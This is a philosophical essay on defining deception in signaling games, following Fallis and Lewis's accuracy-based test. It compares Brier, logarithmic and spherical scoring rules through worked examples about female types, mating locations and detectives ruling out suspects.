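A signal can mislead without being deceptive. Krstić (2023), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, describes a group of monkeys in which a low-ranking male sometimes gives a leopard alarm when a new male tries to join. The others flee into the trees, and the newcomer can't join. Suppose instead that the caller has mistaken a bush for a leopard. The other monkeys are misled just as badly, but he hasn't deceived them.

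Fallis and Lewis handle this with a condition on the sender. A misleading signal is deceptive only if the sender benefits from it in a way that makes her sending it no accident. They say this can happen, for example, because the signal is part of an equilibrium strategy or because selection is making it more common.

System 1.2 is their example of deception at equilibrium. Females of every type already get the maximum of 10, compared with an average of 4.7 if they revealed their type, so no other rule could do better. Nobody can gain by changing, which is a good explanation for why amphibious females keep sending M1.

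One possible objection is that the population may have ended up in System 1.2 by chance, since Game 1 has many equilibria and some, like System 1.1, contain no misleading signals. Fallis and Lewis reply that a large number of the equilibria do. Suppose terrestrial females send M1 with probability x, amphibious females send it with probability y, and both otherwise send M2. If x and y are both between 1/5 and 4/5 and x is more than twice y, the male goes to the beach after either signal, and M1 misleads him whenever an amphibious female sends it.

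This reply shows that the example doesn't depend on exact fractions, but not that an amphibious female benefits from misleading the male. In System 1.2 she would also get 10 by sending M2, which brings him closer to the truth. Females in System 1.1 get 10 every time without misleading anybody. The mixing does have a use, because if only terrestrial females sent M1, the male would take them to dry land, where they get 2. But if both types sent M1 equally often, he would also stay on the beach, and he would end up at (1/2, 1/2, 0), as in System 1.1. Fallis and Lewis concede that selection doesn't make M1 more common among amphibious females in System 1.2, although it doesn't make it rarer either. The equilibrium explains why the misleading signals persist, but not why females send them instead of equally beneficial signals that don't mislead.

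### Deception that selection favours

Their other example, System 3.2, avoids this difficulty. It belongs to Game 3, which has the same three types of female and the same three places, but different payoffs. The three types are equally common, and the female's payoff is again listed first.

| State | A1: dry land | A2: water | A3: beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: terrestrial | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
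| S2: amphibious | 5, 0 | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
| S3: aquatic | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Every female would get a payoff of 10 if the male knew her type, so none has a reason to hide it. But suppose the females have so far developed only two signals. In System 3.1, terrestrial females send M1 and the others send M2. A male who receives M1 goes to dry land. A male who receives M2 goes to the beach, where his expected payoff is 6, compared with 5 in the water. Amphibious females then get only 2.

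An amphibious female who sends M1 is taken to dry land and gets 5. Under the replicator dynamics, amphibious females therefore send M1 more and more often. System 3.2 is the point at which they send it with probability 2/7. The male's posterior after M1 is then

P(S1 | M1) = 1 / (1 + 2/7) = 7/9

and 2/9 for S2. This is the posterior that M1 produces in System 1.2, so M1 misleads him here too when the female is amphibious. He still does best to go to dry land after M1 and to the beach after M2, even if he knows exactly how often amphibious females do this.

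System 3.2 is not an equilibrium, since amphibious females would do better by sending M1 every time. Selection is already making M1 more common, because it gives them a payoff of 5, while their average across both signals is 2.9. A female who invented a third signal wouldn't gain by it at first, because it would mean nothing to the male and he would go to the beach, where she gets 2. Misleading him therefore gives her a higher payoff than anything else she can do at the time, which was not true in System 1.2.

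If nothing else changes, this deception eventually ends, because M1 becomes weaker evidence that a female is terrestrial as more amphibious females imitate terrestrial ones. Let z be the probability that an amphibious female sends M1. The male's posterior for S2 after M1 is z / (1 + z). While z is less than 1/2, this is below his prior of 1/3, so M1 misleads him about amphibious females under the assumptions of the previous argument. Once amphibious females always send M1, his posterior after M1 is (1/2, 1/2, 0), as in System 1.1, and M1 no longer misleads him.

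System 3.2 isn't deceptive under Skyrms's definition. An amphibious female gets a payoff of 5 for misleading the male but would get 10 if he knew her type, so by Skyrms's standard she doesn't benefit. But she can't tell him her type, because she has only two signals and the other types use them too. Fallis and Lewis conclude that Skyrms's definition is too narrow as well as too broad.

System 2.1, the two-state system they used to criticise his benefit condition, shows the opposite error. M1 lowers the probability of the true state S2 from 1/2 to 1/3, so it misleads on any measure. But selection makes it rarer, because it earns the sender 4 when her average payoff in that state is 4.5. If she had previously told the receiver nothing, switching to System 2.1 would have cut her average payoff over both states from 12 to 8.3, so her use of M1 may well be a mistake. If she had previously revealed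 everything, the switch would have raised it from 6 to 8.3, and Fallis and Lewis allow that M1 could then be deceptive. To tell whether M1 is a mistake or deceptive, one has to know how the sender came to use it, as well as the payoffs and probabilities.

### Deception that does the receiver no harm

This definition does not require the signal to harm the receiver. Biologists disagree about whether deception must be harmful. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, notes that Maynard Smith and Harper's influential definition requires harm to the receiver, while Searcy and Nowicki's does not. Birch's example of a harmless deception is a teacher whose student asks whether her essay is the worst in the class. It is, but the teacher says it isn't. The lie moves the student's probabilities away from the truth, but it may spare her some misery. Fallis and Lewis see no reason to deny that this is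 deception.

System 3.2 illustrates their other reason for dropping the harm condition, which is that the receiver's loss doesn't help explain why the signal persists. Selection favours M1 there because it gets amphibious females 5 instead of 2. Selection would favour M1 just as strongly if the male got 3 instead of 0 on dry land with an amphibious female, which would leave him better off than on the beach.

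Birch also explains that biologists favor the harm condition because it lets them define deception by its effect on the receiver, without having to say what a signal means. It is often unclear whether an animal's signal has a content that could be false. A definition must also exclude useful but ambiguous signals, such as one that covers two states because the sender has too few signals. Without the receiver's loss, Skyrms's definition would count any such signal as deceptive when the sender systematically gained by it. An accuracy test doesn't assign a meaning to the signal either, and it doesn't count a signal as misleading merely because it is ambiguous. Fallis and Lewis therefore have little need for the harm condition.

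Pied babblers may provide a real case. According to Birch, their fledglings associate a "purr" call with food. After an alarm call, adults sometimes purr when there is no food, which leads the fledglings away from a predator. If the call raises a fledgling's probability that food is present, it misleads the fledgling while helping it survive. If the fledglings are related to the adults, the adults' genes benefit, which satisfies the condition on the sender because Fallis and Lewis count benefits to relatives. However, the call may not mislead a calibrated fledgling. If adults usually purr without food after an alarm, the fledgling's probabilities would already reflect this.

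White lies between unrelated people are harder to fit into Fallis and Lewis's framework, which requires that the sender benefit. A teacher who lies to spare a student's feelings may gain nothing. Fallis and Lewis concede that their framework may not cover such intentional deception, though they think people usually deceive because it benefits them. Krstić agrees that making someone's degree of belief less accurate is enough to mislead them, but requires that misleading be the function of the behaviour rather than that the sender benefit.

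### A criterion and clear cases

Fallis and Lewis don't claim to have a finished formula. For the condition on the sender, they give examples of benefits that make a signal no accident, but leave open what a complete list would contain. These benefits can occur separately. M1 in System 1.2 is part of an equilibrium that selection doesn't promote, while M1 in System 3.2 is becoming more common outside any equilibrium.

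The accuracy condition is exact once someone has chosen a scoring rule, but Lewis and Fallis don't choose one in their work on deception. The choice doesn't affect their examples, and they expect the proposed measures to agree in most cases. Elsewhere they reject the Brier rule because it sometimes gives a worse score to someone who has just ruled out a false possibility. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, considers their case against the rule hasty, and Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, return to the Brier rule's role in theories of accuracy. A biologist can accept the verdicts on Systems 1.1, 1.2 and 3.2 before that dispute is settled, but for signals on which the rules disagree, the definition gives no answer until someone chooses a rule.

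## Where scoring rules disagree about whether a signal misleads

Fallis and Lewis can leave the choice of scoring rule open because their examples start with equally probable states. Suppose instead that the onlooker in the shell game knows the performer favours the middle cup, so her probabilities start at (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The ball is under the first cup. She turns over the third cup and finds it empty, so her probabilities become (1/3, 2/3, 0).

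As in the original game, she has ruled out a false state and learned nothing about the other two. She now assigns the true state a higher probability, and her inaccuracy falls on the logarithmic and spherical rules. On the Brier rule it rises from 0.875 to 0.889, so by that rule seeing the empty cup has misled her.

The same thing can happen to the male in Game 1. Suppose a quarter of the females are terrestrial, half are amphibious and a quarter are aquatic, and they use the signals of System 1.1. M1 now changes his probabilities from (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) to (1/3, 2/3, 0). He still goes to the beach and females of every type still get 10, so the system remains an equilibrium. But by the Brier rule, a terrestrial female who sends M1 misleads him, although she only withholds which of two types she is. Fallis and Lewis introduced the accuracy test partly so that such signals would not count as deceptive,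 but with these priors and the Brier rule, some of them still do.

Each of the three rules can be the odd one out. S1 is the true state throughout this table.

| Change in the receiver's probabilities | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical | Misled on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) to (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 0.875 to 0.889 | 1.386 to 1.099 | 0.592 to 0.553 | Brier only |
| (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) to (0.18, 0.41, 0.41) | 1.140 to 1.009 | 1.609 to 1.715 | 0.728 to 0.704 | logarithmic only |
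| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0.140 to 0.125 | 0.357 to 0.288 | 0.047 to 0.051 | spherical only |

The change to (0.18, 0.41, 0.41) is calculated from the formulas, not taken from the literature. A sender produces it in a calibrated receiver by sending a signal with probability 0.18 in S1, about 0.117 in S2 and 0.82 in S3. The signal slightly lowers the receiver's probability for the true state, so it misleads on the logarithmic rule. But the receiver began with 0.7 on a single false state and ends with 0.41 on each of the two false states. On the other two rules, this more even spread improves his accuracy by more than the drop in the true state's probability reduces it.

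With only two states, all truth-directed rules agree on whether a signal misleads, because the false state loses whatever probability the true one gains. With three or more states, an even prior removes some of the disagreement. A receiver who gives n states equal probability has a Brier inaccuracy of (n − 1)/n, which always falls when he rules out a false one. Fallis and Lewis's argument about the intermediate distribution also applies to any signal that lowers the true state's probability from an even prior.

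Scoring rules can disagree about a signal that slightly raises the true state's probability. Suppose the three types in Game 1 are equally common, as in the original game, and that terrestrial females send M1 with probability 0.6 and amphibious females send it with probability 0.4. The male's posterior after M1 is (0.6, 0.4, 0). If the female is amphibious, the true state's probability rises from 1/3 to 0.4, so M1 informs him on the logarithmic rule. But his Brier inaccuracy rises from 0.667 to 0.72 and his spherical inaccuracy from 0.423 to 0.445, so M1 misleads him on those two rules.

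### The Elimination principle

In 2016, Fallis and Lewis used the change from (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) to (1/3, 2/3, 0) to argue that the Brier rule does not measure accuracy properly. They reasoned that an experiment that definitively rules out a false hypothesis, and has no bearing on the rest, must bring a scientist closer to the truth, but under the Brier rule her accuracy sometimes falls.

Lewis and Fallis later turned this into a requirement, called Elimination, on measures of inaccuracy. Suppose two probability distributions cover the same states, and the first gives zero probability to a false state while the second gives it a positive probability. If the probabilities of the remaining states have the same ratios in both, the first distribution must count as more accurate.

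Their example is a detective who knows that Tom, Dick or Harry committed a murder. Tom did it, but she starts with probabilities of 1/7 for Tom and 3/7 for each of the others. She then finds evidence that clears Harry but does not distinguish between Tom and Dick, so her probabilities become 1/4 for Tom, 3/4 for Dick and 0 for Harry. Her Brier inaccuracy rises from 1.10 to 1.13.

With more suspects the problem gets worse. Suppose there are many innocent suspects, and the detective thinks each of them three times as likely to be guilty as the murderer. When n innocent suspects remain, her Brier inaccuracy is

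9n(n + 1) / (3n + 1)²

The detective's Brier inaccuracy is 1.030 with ten innocent suspects left. It rises to 1.080 with three left, 1.102 with two and 1.125 with one, then drops to zero when she clears the last of them. Each step brings her closer to identifying the murderer, but on the Brier rule every step except the last misleads her. Lewis and Fallis add that scientists rarely take that last step of eliminating every alternative to a true hypothesis. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) look for such cases in the history of science. One candidate is an experiment that gave evidence against the hypothesis that the liver continuously produces blood.

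The logarithmic rule satisfies Elimination because ruling out a false state always raises the probability of the true one. The spherical rule also satisfies it. A spherical score depends only on the ratios between the probabilities, so dropping a false state just removes one term from the sum under the square root, which lowers the inaccuracy.

Whether the detective was right to trust the evidence is a different question from whether it brought her closer to the truth. A defender of the Brier rule might argue that her *expected* inaccuracy falls at every step, and that she can't do better than that, but this only addresses whether she was right to trust the evidence. Jeffrey Dunn, who defends the Brier rule's verdict in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, agrees that a measure of accuracy has to show correctly whether she got closer to the truth. A theory of deception also needs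 such a measure, since a calibrated receiver is always right to trust a signal on average, even when it misleads him.

Good evidence can mislead. If a fair coin lands heads five times in a row, someone who had wondered whether it was biased will reasonably move away from the truth. Lewis and Fallis deny that the detective is in this position. Five heads are more likely if the coin is biased towards heads than if it is fair, whereas the evidence about Harry is equally likely whether Tom or Dick is guilty. That evidence also can't arise if Harry is guilty, so it can't wrongly clear him.

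They also think it isn't enough to require that enquiry start from an even prior. A detective who starts with one might still find misleading evidence against Tom and end up with the same lopsided probabilities. On the Brier rule, clearing innocent suspects after that wouldn't improve her accuracy until she cleared the last one.

The Brier rule's strict propriety doesn't answer this objection. Lewis and Fallis describe a version of the rule that gives nearly all the weight to a single proposition, such as "squirrels eat nuts", and a millionth as much to each of the others. This version is also strictly proper, but nobody would use it to measure the overall accuracy of a person's opinions.

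### False states that are close to the truth

Dunn answers that eliminating a false state can make someone less accurate. He starts with ordinary belief. Suppose it is Monday, and a man believes that it is Monday or Tuesday. He also believes many false things of the form "if it is Monday, then X". When he learns that it isn't Tuesday, he comes to believe all the Xs. He has ruled out a false state but now has many more false beliefs.

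Dunn's version with probabilities has three propositions, A, B and C, all of them true. Each could have been false, so there are eight possible states. The agent gives positive probability to five of them.

| State | Before learning A | After learning A |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C all true (the actual state) | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |
| only C false | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |
| only B false | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |
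| B and C false | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| only A false | 0.8 | 0 |

Learning A rules out the state in which only A is false and leaves the others in the same ratios, so this is an elimination case. The agent's probability for A rises from 0.2 to 1, but his probabilities for B and C fall from about 0.81 to 0.03, which Dunn calls "a bad trade". The state he ruled out differs from the truth on one proposition, and most of its probability moved to a state that differs on two. Dunn concludes that Elimination is false and that the logarithmic rule, under which the agent's accuracy improved, is not the right measure of accuracy.

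The ordinary Brier rule agrees with Dunn here, but only by luck. Suppose the probabilities are the same but B is false, while A and C are true. The probability of the actual state still rises from 0.0033 to 0.0167, so the Brier scores are the same as before and the agent still seems to become less accurate. But his probability that B is false has risen from 0.19 to 0.97, and his probability for A has risen to 1. Only his probability for C has fallen. Dunn thinks the agent has become more accurate this time.

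Dunn therefore proposes to score propositions rather than states. Each proposition X has a weight λ(X), and a strictly proper score s gives a penalty s(X) for the probability that a distribution assigns to X. The distribution's inaccuracy is the sum of λ(X) × s(X) over all propositions. If A, B and C each have a weight of 1, the other propositions have negligible weights and s is the squared distance from the truth, the agent's inaccuracy rises from 0.71 to 1.87 when B is true and falls from 1.33 to 0.94 when B is false.

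The weights are essential because scoring every proposition equally would not favor states that seem closer to the truth. The philosopher Graham Oddie pointed out that such states don't agree with the truth on a larger share of all the propositions one can build from A, B and C. Dunn lets the interests of the agent, or of whoever is scoring her, determine the weights.

These interests can reverse a verdict. Suppose it will be both rainy and windy. A forecaster gives this a probability of 0.1, and gives 0.3 each to rain alone, wind alone and neither. She then rules out neither, which raises her probability for the truth to 0.14 and those for rain alone and wind alone to 0.43 each. Her overall probabilities for rain and for wind each rise from 0.4 to 0.57, so she has improved if those are what matter. But her probability that rain and wind go together, with both occurring or neither, falls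 from 0.4 to 0.14, so she has got worse if that is the question of interest.

On this view, whether a signal misled the forecaster may depend on what she, or whoever is scoring her, wanted to know. This may suit human deception, where a liar often cares about one question in particular. It works less well for a theory that also has to cover bacteria, unless the receiver's payoffs can determine how much weight each question gets.

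Lewis and Fallis accept Dunn's description of the eight-state example but not his conclusion. They say that verisimilitude, or closeness to the truth, can outweigh accuracy, but that Elimination is a principle about accuracy alone. Schoenfield (2022) similarly separates the two, holding that one person can be more accurate than another who puts more credence in possibilities resembling the actual world. Lewis and Fallis take no side in the dispute over whether a single measure can combine accuracy and verisimilitude. They point out that neither Dick nor Harry seems closer to being Tom, so verisimilitude can't explain why clearing Harry should make the detective less accurate.

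This reply protects the principle. But if a sender truthfully rules out a nearly correct state to push the receiver towards a badly wrong one, it is natural to say that she has misled him. Someone who accepts Lewis and Fallis's distinction must either deny that she has misled him or allow that a signal can mislead without reducing the receiver's accuracy.

### Error concentrated on one false state

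Dunn also defends the Brier rule for cases where verisimilitude plays no part. He argues that a person should give more probability to the truth and less to each falsehood. Being certain of one falsehood is as bad as possible by both standards, but spreading the probability over several falsehoods is better by the second. Going from (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) to (1/3, 2/3, 0) can therefore be a loss, because it puts too much probability on one false state. Dunn admits that strictly proper rules differ on how much is too much, and he doesn't choose between them.

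Brian Knab and Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2015 that accuracy depends only on the total credence in the true theory and the total credence in false ones, a principle Dunn quotes. If they are right, concentrating credence on fewer false theories doesn't reduce accuracy, and Dunn's defence fails.

Lewis and Fallis take a position between them. They accept for the sake of argument that concentration matters, and agree that a detective who goes from (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/7, 6/7, 0) when Tom is guilty has become less accurate, because her probability for Tom stays at 1/7 and nothing offsets the concentration. But when the evidence clears Harry and takes her to (1/4, 3/4, 0), her probability for Tom rises to 1/4, and they think this rise is enough to offset the concentration.

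Raising the probability of the true state may not seem enough to keep a signal from misleading when that state starts out very improbable. Suppose the first of three states is true, and someone's probabilities go from (0.001, 0.4995, 0.4995) to (0.002, 0.998, 0). Their confidence in the truth rises by only 0.001, while their confidence in a falsehood rises by almost 0.5. Lewis and Fallis answer that we should compare ratios. The probability of the truth has doubled and that of the falsehood has almost doubled, so the evidence hasn't favoured the falsehood over the truth, and ruling out the third state is an improvement with no offsetting loss.

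They also use an example like Dunn's to argue against him. Suppose A is certainly true, and the agent gives probability 1/6 to B and C both being true, 1/2 to B alone, 1/6 to C alone and 1/6 to neither. In fact neither is true. She learns that C is false, which leaves 3/4 on B alone and 1/4 on neither. This rules out two false states, including the one that was wrong about both B and C, so she seems to have gained in verisimilitude too. But her Brier inaccuracy rises from 1 to 9/8. Even if only the propositions A, B and C count, as Dunn recommends, it rises slightly, from 80/144 to 81/144. Concentrated error would have to matter a great deal to outweigh both the removal of two false states and the apparent gain in verisimilitude.

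Dunn did force one amendment. Elimination originally implied that going from (0, 1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1, 0) is an improvement when the first state is true, which is hard to believe. In the amended version, eliminating a false state never reduces accuracy, and increases it unless the true state has probability zero. Lewis and Fallis then have to say that the change from (0, 1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1, 0) makes no difference to accuracy. They concede that this is not very intuitive, but it follows if elimination is always an improvement when the truth has positive probability and mere concentration is always a loss, since this change is the limiting case of both.

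This has a surprising consequence for rules that score propositions one at a time. Let s(x) be the penalty for giving probability x to a falsehood, and suppose the penalty for giving probability 1 − x to a truth is the same. Strict propriety requires someone with probability 1/2 to expect a lower penalty from keeping it than from moving to 1, which means

s(1/2) < 1/2 × s(0) + 1/2 × s(1)

Doubling both sides gives 2s(1/2) < s(0) + s(1). The left side is the total penalty on the false states for (0, 1/2, 1/2), and the right side is the total for (0, 1, 0). The true state's penalty is the same in both, so concentrating the probability on one false state makes the total worse. If the penalty is continuous, the same holds when the true state has a tiny positive probability, and the change is then an elimination case. Every continuous rule of this kind therefore violates Elimination, including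 the versions of the logarithmic and spherical rules that add up scores for separate propositions. Under that version of the logarithmic rule, going from (1/13, 6/13, 6/13) to (1/7, 6/7, 0) raises inaccuracy from 3.80 to 3.89.

Epistemologists use additive rules to argue that a person's credences ought to obey the laws of probability, so giving up those rules would weaken their argument. This matters less for deception, because the credences of receivers in signaling games obey those laws by assumption.

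### Ratios and differences

Park questions whether the evidence about Harry affects Tom and Dick equally. Their probabilities keep the same ratio, but Tom's rises by 3/28 and Dick's by 9/28. Park instead suggests the principle that if the true state's probability rises by at least as much as every other state's, the new distribution is no less accurate than the old one.

The Brier rule satisfies this principle, as a short calculation shows. Let di be the change in the probability of state i, and let dt be the change for the true state. Brier inaccuracy falls by

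[dt − the average of di weighted by the prior] + [dt − the average of di weighted by the posterior]

If no state gains more than the true one, neither average can exceed dt, so inaccuracy can't rise. The formula also explains the verdict on the detective, because Dick gains three times as much as Tom and has most of the weight in the posterior average.

The spherical rule violates Park's principle. When the probabilities change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.75, 0.25, 0), the true state and one false state both gain 0.05, but spherical inaccuracy rises. So if differences are the right measure, the problem lies with the spherical rule instead of the Brier rule. The logarithmic rule satisfies both Park's principle and Elimination, so it avoids the problem whether or not differences are the right measure.

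Park also objects to ratios. Someone draws a card from a well-shuffled deck, and you hold a ticket in a lottery that will take place only if the card is a heart. The states are a heart and a winning ticket, a heart and a losing ticket, a diamond, and a black card. Learning that the card isn't black doubles the probability of each remaining state, however unlikely your ticket was to win. But Park thinks that evidence supports a detailed claim less than a simple one, and that learning the card's colour hardly supports the claim that it is a heart *and* you will win.

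The Brier rule is sensitive to this. Suppose you are going to win. If your chance of winning was 1/2, learning that the card isn't black lowers your inaccuracy from 1.094 to 0.875. If your chance was 1/100, learning this raises your inaccuracy from 1.369 to 1.485. The inaccuracy rises whenever the chance was below about 0.152. Park counts this sensitivity in the rule's favour. But if we use the rule to measure deception, someone who truthfully tells you the card isn't black misleads you when you are going to win and your chance of winning was that low. The same remark would inform you if the states were just heart, diamond and black.

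Park's weaker alternative combines the two ideas: an elimination case counts as an improvement only if the remaining states' probabilities keep their ratios and the probabilities that each of them is false also keep theirs. This is possible only if the remaining states started out equally probable, and in that case all the strictly proper rules under discussion agree. The verdict on M1 in System 1.1 therefore doesn't depend on which of these rules is used, but Elimination's broader claim does.

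Signaling games give another reason to prefer ratios. If a sender uses a signal equally often in two states, the signal leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged whatever the prior, but how much each probability rises depends on the prior. Ratios therefore reflect what the sender has done to distinguish the states, and a terrestrial female in System 1.1 has done nothing to make the male think she is amphibious. But Fallis and Lewis define misleading by the receiver's resulting beliefs, which also depend on his prior. A defender of the Brier rule can accept the point about the sender and still say that the male is now further from the truth.

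### Scoring only the true state

If the falsity distribution really doesn't matter, there is almost no choice left. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, builds on a theorem that Shuford, Albert and Massengill published in 1966. Suppose the inaccuracy of a distribution is some function f of the probability it gives to the true state, and someone has probabilities p1, p2 and p3 for three states. By strict propriety, she can't lower her expected inaccuracy by shifting a little probability from the first state to the second. When f is differentiable, this requires

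p1 × f′(p1) = p2 × f′(p2)

This must hold for all probabilities, so p × f′(p) is constant, and f(p) must be a constant multiple of −ln p. McCutcheon proves the same result without assuming that f is differentiable. With three or more states, the logarithmic rule is therefore the only strictly proper rule that uses the true state's probability alone.

McCutcheon gives two main reasons to use that probability alone. One is that accuracy should match confirmation. If two hypotheses about the chances give the observed outcome the same probability, observing it confirms neither over the other, so neither should count as more accurate.

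The other is an example about two people, Amy and Beatrice. A coin of unknown bias is about to be tossed, and if it lands tails, someone will roll a die of unknown bias. Amy gives 0.7 to heads, 0.1 to tails and a six, and 0.2 to tails and another number. Beatrice gives the same outcomes 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. The coin lands heads. Under the Brier rule, Amy's inaccuracy is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135, although they were equally confident of heads and differed only about a die that nobody rolled. A signal that changed Beatrice's probabilities into Amy's would therefore mislead her under the Brier rule by changing her opinion about that die.

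William Roche and Tomoji Shogenji also defend the logarithmic rule. One attraction of the rule is its connection with information. If someone is guessing a number from 1 to 1024 and learns that it is at most 512, the probability of the right number doubles, a gain of one bit. McCutcheon treats inaccuracy as the number of bits a person still lacks. In these units, the accuracy loss from a signal is Skyrms's entry for the true state with the sign reversed.

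Critics often complain that the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to the truth. McCutcheon thinks such people deserve the penalty, since they would accept any bet against the truth. The problem doesn't arise for calibrated receivers, because if a state has a positive prior and the sender sometimes sends M in it, the receiver's posterior for that state after M can't be zero.

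Another objection comes from Joyce, who once required that the midpoint between two equally inaccurate distributions be more accurate than either. With three states, the logarithmic rule violates this. When the first state is true, (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) have the same score as their midpoint, Beatrice's distribution. Joyce thought a pill that randomly nudged a person's credences should count as a risk to her accuracy. McCutcheon replies that there is no such risk when the nudges leave the truth's probability alone, but this won't persuade someone who thinks the falsity distribution matters.

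### What each rule implies about deception

The logarithmic rule is the easiest to apply, since a biologist needs only the true state's probability before and after the signal, and it counts every elimination case as informative. But it never counts a signal as misleading if the signal only moves suspicion from one innocent person to another. Suppose Tom, the murderer, plants evidence that shifts the detective's probabilities from (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/7, 6/7, 0). She is now almost sure that Dick did it, but Tom's probability is still 1/7, so on the logarithmic rule he hasn't misled her. The Brier rule counts the evidence as misleading, because her inaccuracy rises from 1.10 to 1.47.

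The spherical rule fits Lewis and Fallis's judgments best. Under this rule, Tom's planted evidence misleads, raising inaccuracy from 0.771 to 0.836, while clearing Harry informs. Park's example against the rule is also less damaging in a signaling game, because to move a receiver from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.75, 0.25, 0), the sender must be more likely to send the signal in the false state S2 than in the true state S1. Someone who thinks in ratios can reasonably say that such a signal might mislead, since it favours S2 over S1.

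Tom's planted evidence also counts as misleading under the Brier rule, but so does some withholding. This is hard to reconcile with Fallis and Lewis's argument against Skyrms. They object that his test counts the sight of an empty cup as misleading, but under the Brier rule they would have to accept the same result for the onlooker who knows that the performer favours the middle cup. Their objection extends to uneven priors only if they choose a rule that satisfies Elimination.

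The choice of scoring rule also determines when the deception in Game 3 ends as amphibious females send M1 more often. On the logarithmic rule, M1 stops misleading males about these females once they send it half the time. On the spherical rule this happens at about 0.71, and on the Brier rule at about 0.73. Between 0.5 and 0.71, a biologist using the logarithmic rule would say that the deception was over, while one using either of the other rules would say that it was continuing, even if they agreed about every probability and payoff in the population.

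Levinstein relates scoring rules to decisions. A less accurate credence makes wrong decisions more likely, and averaging the resulting losses over the decisions a person might face produces a proper scoring rule. Different rules correspond to different assumptions about which decisions matter. In a signaling game, we already know which decision the receiver faces. When a quarter of the females are terrestrial and half are amphibious, a male with no signal goes to the water, where he gets nothing from a terrestrial female. If she sends M1, he goes to the beach and gets 8. It is hard to find support in his choice for counting her signal as misleading, as the Brier rule does.

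### How finely to divide the states

All these verdicts assume a particular list of states, and a different list can reverse them. The onlooker's probabilities went from (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) to (1/3, 2/3, 0) when she saw the empty cup. Suppose the middle cup has two compartments, equally likely to hold the ball. If she counts them as separate states, her probabilities go from (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), and her Brier inaccuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.667. The empty cup then no longer misleads her, although the ball's location, the cup she turned over and her confidence in the truth are the same under both lists.

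The spherical rule avoids this reversal because it satisfies Elimination, but it allows others. When the receiver's probabilities change from (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) to (0.18, 0.41, 0.41), he becomes better informed according to both the Brier and spherical rules. If we merge S2 and S3 into a single state, "not S1", his probabilities go from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.18, 0.82), and he is misled according to every rule.

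McCutcheon shows that scoring two questions together can give a different result from scoring them separately. One forecaster gives a probability of 1/2 to rain in New York and 1/2 to rain in Tokyo. A second gives 1/3 and 4/5. Both treat the cities as independent, and it rains in both. If we add up the squared errors for the two cities, the second forecaster is more accurate, with a total of 0.484 against 0.5. If we apply the Brier rule to the four combinations of weather, the first is more accurate, with a score of 0.75 against 0.844. A signal that moved someone from the first forecaster's probabilities to the second's would inform her about the cities separately but mislead her about the combinations.

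The total is the same either way under the logarithmic rule. The rule uses only the probability of the true state, so dividing the false states differently doesn't change the total either. But merging the true state with a false one can change it. If S1 and S3 become a single state, the change from (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) to (0.18, 0.41, 0.41) raises the true state's probability from 0.3 to 0.59. So the signal informed the receiver about whether S2 was false, even though it misled him about whether S1 was true.

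Even in System 1.2, whether a signal misleads depends on which possibilities are listed. When an amphibious female sends M1, she misleads the male about her type by every rule discussed here. But if the only question is whether she can mate on the beach, terrestrial and amphibious females count as one possibility, and M1 raises his probability for the truth from 2/3 to 1.

The payoffs give some guidance on which states to distinguish. Terrestrial and amphibious females belong in separate states because, on dry land, the male gets 10 from one and nothing from the other. The two compartments of the middle cup make no difference to anyone's payoff, so there is no reason to separate them. Dividing states this way would avoid arbitrary divisions, but it would require using payoffs to decide whether a signal misleads, whereas Fallis and Lewis use them only to decide whether a misleading signal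 is deceptive.

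## How much a signal misleads

The accuracy test uses a subtraction to determine whether a signal misleads the receiver, and the difference also measures how much. A signal with an accuracy loss of 0.5 misleads him more than one with a loss of 0.1, and a negative loss means that his probabilities have improved. A biologist needs the size of the loss as well as its sign to tell whether deception in a population is growing or dying out.

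In Game 3, for example, M1 misleads the male less as amphibious females send it more often. The logarithmic rule with base 2 measures his loss of accuracy in bits, and a loss of one bit means that the probability he assigns to the true state has halved. He loses 1.87 bits from M1 when amphibious females send it a tenth of the time, 0.58 bits when they send it 2/7 of the time, and nothing when they send it half the time.

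The scoring rules give different points at which this deception ends, but the difference looks less serious given how small the remaining effect is. When amphibious females send M1 three fifths of the time, it improves the male's accuracy by 0.17 bits on the logarithmic rule and worsens it by 0.11 on the Brier rule. The Brier loss is 0.99 when they send M1 a tenth of the time, so the rules give opposite results only after most of the effect has gone.

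### Distance from the truth in bits

The logarithmic loss has a simple form, which follows from the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence from a distribution t to a distribution b is

D(t, b) = t1 × log(t1 / b1) + … + tn × log(tn / bn)

where any term with ti = 0 counts as zero. Now let t be the distribution that gives probability 1 to the true state, i. Every term but one disappears, which leaves

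D(t, b) = log(1 / bi) = −log bi

This is the logarithmic rule. The order of the two distributions matters, because D(b, t) would be infinite for any receiver who gave a false state even a tiny probability. Subtracting the prior's divergence from the posterior's gives

accuracy loss = log(prior probability of the true state / posterior probability of the true state)

In System 1.2, M1 changes the male's probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (7/9, 2/9, 0). His loss is log2(3/7), or −1.22 bits, if the female is terrestrial, and log2(3/2), or 0.58 bits, if she is amphibious. The average in the last row is weighted because terrestrial females send seven out of nine M1 signals.

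| Female who sends M1 in System 1.2 | Loss in bits | Brier loss | Spherical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | −1.22 | −0.568 | −0.384 |
| Amphibious | 0.58 | 0.543 | 0.303 |
| Average | −0.82 | −0.321 | −0.232 |

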